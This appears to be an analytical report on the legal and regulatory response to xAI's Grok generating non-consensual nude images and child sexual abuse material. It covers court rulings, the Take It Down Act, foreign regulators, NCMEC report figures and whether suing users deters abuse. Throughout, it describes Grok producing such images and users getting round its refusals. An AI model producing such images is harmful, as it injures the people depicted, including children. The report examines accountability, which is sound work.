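xAI could answer that Grok's images are its own expression. That would give it a much stronger claim to free speech, but it would undercut the company's Section 230 defence in the victims' cases. A company that wants both defences has to say that users create the images and that it may nevertheless assert their rights.

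Minnesota's position is awkward too. To show that the law regulates conduct, its lawyers wrote that all Grok Imagine does is help users generate content, while victims suing xAI argue almost the opposite. The state also relied on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit gave a website immunity under Section 230 by distinguishing a tool from its users' content. xAI's lawyers may quote that passage of the brief in California, although it does not bind the victims.

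### The rulings so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, denying xAI an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm while the case went on. Frank reasoned that a company that genuinely feared such harm would not have waited almost three months after the governor signed the law. He also found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

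MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that Frank called the questions about the law's constitutionality complex and left them for later. Two weeks earlier, the US Justice Department had filed a statement that some headlines described as backing xAI. Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) explains that the department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but took no side on the injunction.

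xAI appealed on the day it lost. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). This is the latest reported ruling. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) noted. Judges normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it is a good sign for xAI, but nobody can tell which of its arguments they liked.

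The order may also be narrower than the headlines suggest. xAI had asked the lower court to stop enforcement against itself, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and since *Trump v. CASA* (2025) federal judges generally can't protect people outside the case. Other nudification services may therefore still have to obey the law. Ellison is the only defendant, so the order probably doesn't stop a woman in Minnesota from suing xAI herself, though she would still have to overcome any constitutional or Section 230 defence.

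### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. When the subject is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the subject is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

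The Act does not apply to someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague in the Grok app and shows it to nobody, because that person has not published anything. If the picture is CSAM, older federal laws against producing and possessing it apply instead. For pictures of adults, this is the largest difference between the Act and Minnesota's ban, which treats the injury as complete when the tool makes the picture.

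Responsibility is harder to assign when Grok's public account posts the image, because the user requests it but the company's account puts it on X. A prosecutor could argue that the user caused the publication. Prosecuting xAI would require proof that the company knowingly published that image, which is difficult if no employee saw it.

The Act also applies to platforms. Since 19 May 2026, any service that mainly hosts users' content has had to provide a way to report these images. After a valid request from the person depicted, the service must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties from a platform that doesn't comply. X is plainly covered, whether a user or Grok posted the image. The standalone Grok app probably isn't covered where it only returns pictures to the person who asked for them.

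The Act would have done little for the woman who began the San José class action. X left her picture up for three days in January, before the removal duty began. A fake bikini picture also generally falls outside the Act, which defines an intimate image as one that shows uncovered private parts or sexual conduct.

Texas, where xAI wants to litigate, has a law that falls between these two. Levy and Ortutay report that, under the 2025 law, the owner of a website or app can owe damages to a person in a nudified image and may face criminal penalties. This applies if the owner knew that the person had not consented, or did not take the image down promptly when told. The Texas rule would be less burdensome for xAI than Minnesota's, because xAI could defend itself by showing that it didn't know the person had not consented.

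### State attorneys general

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI on 14 January 2026. Two days later he sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the company stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images and CSAM. The letter is a formal warning that Bonta could follow with a lawsuit, but xAI would not be in contempt of court for ignoring it.

Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI on 23 January, asking it to prevent Grok from making these images, not just punish the people who requested them. Bloomberg Government quotes their view that a company investing tens of billions of dollars in AI must "devote sufficient attention and resources" to avoiding such harm. The letter imposed no penalty, but Virginia and Oregon filed suits in November, and a court can order xAI to change its product or pay.

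### Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent that, and remove such content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

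Ofcom investigated X rather than xAI because the Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person in private can fall outside it. Britain closed part of this gap in February by making it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. That offence is aimed mainly at users, which supports xAI's view that they should be held responsible for what they request, but X still has its own duties.

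The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission wanted to know whether X had done this before adding Grok's image functions, and whether it had reduced the risks. X could break the law by skipping the assessment, even if every harmful picture came from a user who lied to Grok. The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It is unclear whether the Commission or Ofcom has reached a final decision on Grok's images.

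### The Dutch court order

The most direct order came from the Amsterdam District Court, which on 26 March told xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 for each day it fails to comply. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online sexual abuse, brought the case.

The court issued the order in summary proceedings, which provide a quick, provisional ruling and leave the full dispute for later. The order still demands more than the removal duty in the Take It Down Act, because it covers creating the image. It came more than two months after X announced its January restrictions, so xAI could not assume those announcements had settled the matter.

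### Temporary blocks in Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines blocked it the next week. All three governments had restored access by 1 February, after xAI gave them assurances about safeguards. Britain investigated xAI but did not ban Grok, although Michigan Public (2026) lists it with Indonesia and Malaysia as having done both.

A block also stops people from using Grok for homework or translation, but it works much faster than a lawsuit. The three governments got commitments from the company within weeks, without having to prove who was responsible for any particular picture.

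### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, had to describe its legal risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public. In a passage that Minnesota's lawyers quoted, SpaceX warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. The company also said in the filing that third parties had already used the technology to spread illegal and harmful content.

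Companies write such warnings broadly, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so this one is not an admission of wrongdoing. But it is in some tension with the Harwood complaint, in which xAI describes Harwood's uploads, his requests and Grok's refusals. xAI evidently has a good deal of insight into what users do on its own service. The warning makes more sense for outside companies that build xAI's models into their own apps, an arrangement the Tennessee teenagers alleged.

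SpaceX also set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, according to Minnesota's brief, which cites a May article in WIRED. Under American accounting rules, a company records such a loss when it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, so SpaceX seems to expect to lose money on some of its legal disputes. The brief links the sum to lawsuits over Grok's images "and other claims" without a breakdown, and some of the lawsuits it lists began after the filing. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what SpaceX expects to pay Grok's victims.

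### How these duties compare with xAI's position against users

| Rule | Who must comply | What breaks it | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's ban | Owner of the tool | A user nudifies a real person | $500,000 per use, plus victims' damages |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Platforms such as X | Leaving a reported image up for more than 48 hours | Civil penalties |
| Texas law of 2025 | Owner of a website or app | Knowing that consent was missing, or slow removal | Damages, possibly criminal penalties |
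| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms such as X | Poor assessment or control of illegal content | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms | Poor assessment or control of serious risks | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Dutch court order | xAI | Making or distributing the images in the Netherlands | €100,000 a day |

Evasion of the kind xAI alleges against Harwood would not excuse the company under Minnesota's law or the Dutch order, because both depend on whether Grok made the image. It would help xAI more with Ofcom or the Commission, which have to judge whether X's precautions were adequate, but how often ordinary requests succeeded is also relevant to that judgment.

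The suits against users can satisfy very few of these duties, because most of the rules require the company to prevent the images or take them down, and the suits come after the images exist. Under the Take It Down Act, X would have to remove a reported image within two days. xAI sued Harwood almost five months after his alleged use of Grok ended.

In Minnesota, xAI objects to paying for a user's misconduct when the company has done its best to prevent it. The objection has some merit, but xAI asks its users to accept a similar risk, because its indemnification clause also has no exception for good faith.

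## Do lawsuits against users reduce abuse?

Lawsuits against users probably don't reduce abuse by much. Police had already arrested both Harwood and Bloodworth when xAI sued them, and anyone tempted to use Grok in the same way has more reason to fear arrest than a lawsuit. The company's reports to NCMEC matter more, because they can lead police to people nobody suspects. Changes to Grok probably matter most, since they affect every user. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of the two suits directly.

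### What xAI's figures count

In the Harwood complaint, xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which led to at least 244 arrests. That is about 1.4 reports per suspended account and at least one arrest for every 302 reports.

These ratios don't show how common abuse was. In the passage that Techdirt reproduced, xAI does not say what the suspended users had done, so some may have broken unrelated rules. One person can also open several accounts, as Harwood allegedly did, and one report can cover a single picture or thousands.

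The ratio of reports to users may also have been different in 2025. Fernández (2026), who runs xAI's government affairs in the Americas, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports that year and later resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. If the resubmissions covered all of the original reports, there were nearly five reports per user. At that rate, the 73,604 reports in the complaint would concern about 15,400 people, and xAI would never have reported most of the accounts it suspended.

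The figures also exclude abuse that xAI didn't detect. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features at the end of March. There was therefore roughly one suspension for every 2,200 monthly users. This low rate could mean that abuse is rare or that xAI catches little of it.

The figures also don't show how much abuse xAI prevented. A report may follow a request that Grok refused or one that it carried out, and xAI gives only the total number of reports. Even a refusal prevents nothing if the user gets the picture on the next attempt. To estimate prevention, an outsider would need to know how many people tried, how many succeeded, and what those who failed did next.

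The number of reports is in doubt. On 22 April, almost three months before the complaint, Fernández wrote that xAI had already submitted more than 127,000 reports in 2026. The complaint's figure is about 53,000 lower, although a running total should only rise. xAI may have counted resubmitted reports in only one figure, or removed duplicates, but it does not appear to have explained the difference publicly.

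The arrest ratio depends heavily on such choices. With 127,000 reports, it is one arrest for every 520. On the other hand, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that only 9% of all reports that year concerned users in the United States. If xAI's reports followed the same pattern and all 244 arrests took place in the United States, there was one arrest for every 27 American reports. The American share of xAI's reports may well be higher than average, and police may make arrests without telling the company. Some investigations were surely also unfinished in July.

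In its complaint against xAI, filed in November, Oregon cites an 88% increase in combined reports from xAI and X Corp., from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The New Year surge probably explains part of that increase. But people also upload CSAM to X that has nothing to do with Grok, and xAI was still resubmitting old reports in early January. Even if xAI had sent all 127,000 of its reports in January, X Corp. would have sent the other 93,000.

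### Reports from other AI companies

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from one company scanning its own training data. The breakdown below is from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

| What the reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
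|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, none with actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Using AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Some use of AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |
| Trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
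| Other uses, including chat | Over 3,000 |

Amazon's reports show that a raw count can be misleading. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that Amazon said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. They came from an automatic comparison with a database of known CSAM. Amazon later had people review them and concluded that 99.6% were false positives, leaving 4,376 confirmed files, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

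The two categories closest to what xAI alleges against Harwood are generating CSAM and trying to generate it from an uploaded file. Together they contain about 37,000 reports from all companies, but xAI alone sent 135,000 reports in 2025. So most of xAI's reports must be elsewhere in the table, if NCMEC counted them as AI-related at all. Many may be among the 133,000 reports that had too little information to classify.

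OpenAI's reports are no easier to interpret. The company made about 80 times as many in the first half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, MediaPost reported, citing Wired. More abuse could explain some of that increase, but so could more users, new image features or better detection. Reports would also fall if a company stopped looking for abuse, even if the abuse continued.

The Internet Watch Foundation offers a partial check because it looks for material online instead of relying on AI companies to report it. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The problem was evidently not shrinking while xAI was suspending accounts. But the count can't show whether the suits worked, because it covers images from any tool, depends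 on how hard the foundation searches, and ends two weeks before xAI sued Harwood.

### How a report becomes an arrest

The legal duty to report CSAM doesn't require a company to look for it. NCMEC's staff and software check whether reported files are already known, assess how urgent the case is and try to locate the user. They then refer the report to police in that area. Police usually ask an internet provider which customer was using an IP address at a given time, and the answer can support a search warrant. Police often find the evidence for charges on the user's phone or computer. In Bloodworth's case, the arrest came two days after the tip.

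The user's location is especially important. Without it, NCMEC can make a report available to federal agencies but can't choose the right local police force, and the internet provider may delete its records before anyone asks for them. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 lacked the user's location. For xAI the share was over half, which put the company on NCMEC's list of 12 companies with particularly poor reports.

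Police also need to see the generated image and the prompt, which show what the user wanted, because an ordinary photograph of a child is not evidence of a crime. Whether an employee has viewed a file can affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police should have obtained a warrant before opening images that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed.

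NCMEC told the Senate committee that police initially could not act on more than 90% of xAI's 2025 reports because they contained too little information about the user. xAI and NCMEC give different accounts of how the problem was fixed. Fernández wrote that xAI "promptly arranged a live meeting" when NCMEC complained. NCMEC said it met xAI's staff but still had to take the problem to X Corp. before xAI resubmitted its past reports with more information.

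The reports improved in 2026. NCMEC noticed a significant change early in the year, and by August xAI was including names, email addresses, login addresses and, where relevant, the user's prompts. The 90% figure, which both Oregon and the plaintiffs in the Tennessee class action cite, describes the 2025 reports as xAI first sent them, so it is poor evidence about later ones.

That makes the allegation by Jane Doe 4, the Wyoming plaintiff in that class action, more important. She alleges that xAI left the man's internet address out of its report about her and ignored police requests for it. xAI sent that report in February 2026, after it says it had fixed the problem.

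Her account and xAI's letter could both be true. Fernández wrote that every report in 2026 contained an "enhanced dataset", which he described as names, email addresses and phone numbers where available. He mentioned internet addresses separately and did not say that every report had them. NCMEC said in August only that most of xAI's reports included a location. Fernández also wrote that xAI helps identify users "pursuant to appropriate legal process", so the company might argue that investigators never sent it a formal order.

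Lieff Cabraser presents her case as part of a pattern, but one report can't establish that. If her account is right, though, xAI would have helped her far more by answering the police than any lawsuit against the man who made the images could, because the police could not search his devices until they knew who he was.

### What a lawsuit adds when the defendant faces prison

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of the research, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the harshness of the penalty. Many offenders don't expect to be caught, so longer sentences do little to deter them.

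Severity can still have some effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, estimated that California's three-strikes law reduced felony arrests among people who already had two strikes by 17% to 20%. Those people faced 25 years to life for another conviction, whereas xAI is threatening its users with a large bill.

For Harwood and Bloodworth, the suits can only add to the severity of punishment. Someone who would risk years in prison is unlikely to be deterred by xAI's legal fees. The suits add even less to the certainty of punishment. xAI has filed two suits and suspended 52,222 accounts, or about one suit for every 26,000 suspensions, and the 244 arrests make prosecution a much more realistic threat than a lawsuit.

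People must also hear about a punishment before it can deter them, and few noticed the Bloodworth suit at first. Bloodworth allegedly used Grok in April, after Musk's January warning and after South Carolina had announced Harwood's arrest. If the allegation is true, neither the warning nor the arrest stopped him, but one case can't show how many others they deterred.

xAI's suits could add more if it chose different defendants. The Take It Down Act does not cover someone who keeps a fake nude of an adult to himself, and police may have little interest in him. xAI has records of what its users request. It could sue such a person without knowing his name and then ask the court to let it demand his identity from his internet provider. This would create a risk of punishment where there is almost none now. It would also be expensive, and many users would reasonably worry about a company combing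 through their private requests for people to sue.

A warning would be much cheaper than a lawsuit. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues (2022) tested warnings on a fake website that advertised "barely legal" pornography. Men who saw an automated warning when they tried to enter were less likely to continue than men who saw none. When Grok refuses a request for a sexual image of a child, it could tell the user that xAI reports such requests to NCMEC. The experiment did not involve AI or people seeking clearly illegal images, so the effect on Grok's users might be smaller. But users would see the warning just after making the request, when a lawsuit in Wichita Falls is unlikely to reach them.

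### The suits by Microsoft and Meta

Technology companies have sued abusers before, though their targets were somewhat different. In 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen credentials, a case Tech Brew compared with Harwood's. Microsoft alleged that the group also sold its access to others.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer members of the group to the police. By Microsoft's own account, the seizure also set members against one another, and some wrote to its lawyers to blame others. It is unclear how long the disruption lasted.

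Microsoft used its suit to find people it could not name and take away something many abusers shared. xAI already knew who Harwood was because police had arrested him. xAI does not allege that he gave anyone else access to Grok, so stopping him would affect only one user.

In June 2025, Meta sued a business, Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI "nudify" apps. The company had kept advertising on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed its ads. Meta sought a court order to keep the company off its platforms and put its own costs at about $289,000. Like xAI, Meta had contributed to the problem it sued over, because it had sold the ads.

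A suit like Meta's is more likely to deter its target, because a business that makes money from nudification needs customers and may give up if advertising becomes too expensive. But the business could return under a new name, and Meta's case concerned the advertisements, not the app. Nothing suggests that the suit measurably reduced the number of fake nudes.

San Francisco's city attorney had more visible success by suing the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. By June 2025, he had announced that ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. Some of their users no doubt went elsewhere, but closing a service affects everyone who used it. This suggests that suits work better against suppliers, which in Grok's case means xAI, than against individual users.

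### Lawsuits compared with safeguards

Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, a safeguard works without anyone knowing who the user is or whether he is afraid of a court.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people try to make a sexual image of a real child and half of them succeed. A better filter that halved their success rate would stop 2,500 of them. To prevent as many successes, the threat of a lawsuit would have to deter 5,000 people from trying, since half of those would have failed anyway. It is hard to believe that two lawsuits could deter half of the people who would otherwise try.

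The drop in images after xAI's first restriction in January is similar evidence, since it came six months before the company sued anyone for making them. The publicity may also have discouraged some users, so the restriction may not have caused the whole drop.

xAI could fairly object that stricter safeguards would push some users to models they can run on their own computers. The developers of such models generally can't see what people ask for, as Michigan Public notes about Stability AI, so nobody would report those users to NCMEC. But many casual users probably wouldn't go to the trouble of switching, and xAI can refuse a request and still report it to NCMEC. Other companies evidently do this, given the 30,000 reports of attempts in 2025.

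Oregon and xAI disagree about how much Grok's safeguards could still improve. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters, independent testing and monitoring of how users got round its restrictions. xAI told Silverman in November that its classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterwards. It also said it had tightened its protections earlier in the year and continues to test them.

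If those checks work well, xAI will have few users left to sue. Otherwise, even a lawsuit every week would reach only a tiny fraction of the accounts it suspends. The best measure of how well the checks work would be the share of prohibited requests that still produce an image. xAI should be able to estimate that share from its own records, but doesn't appear to have published it.
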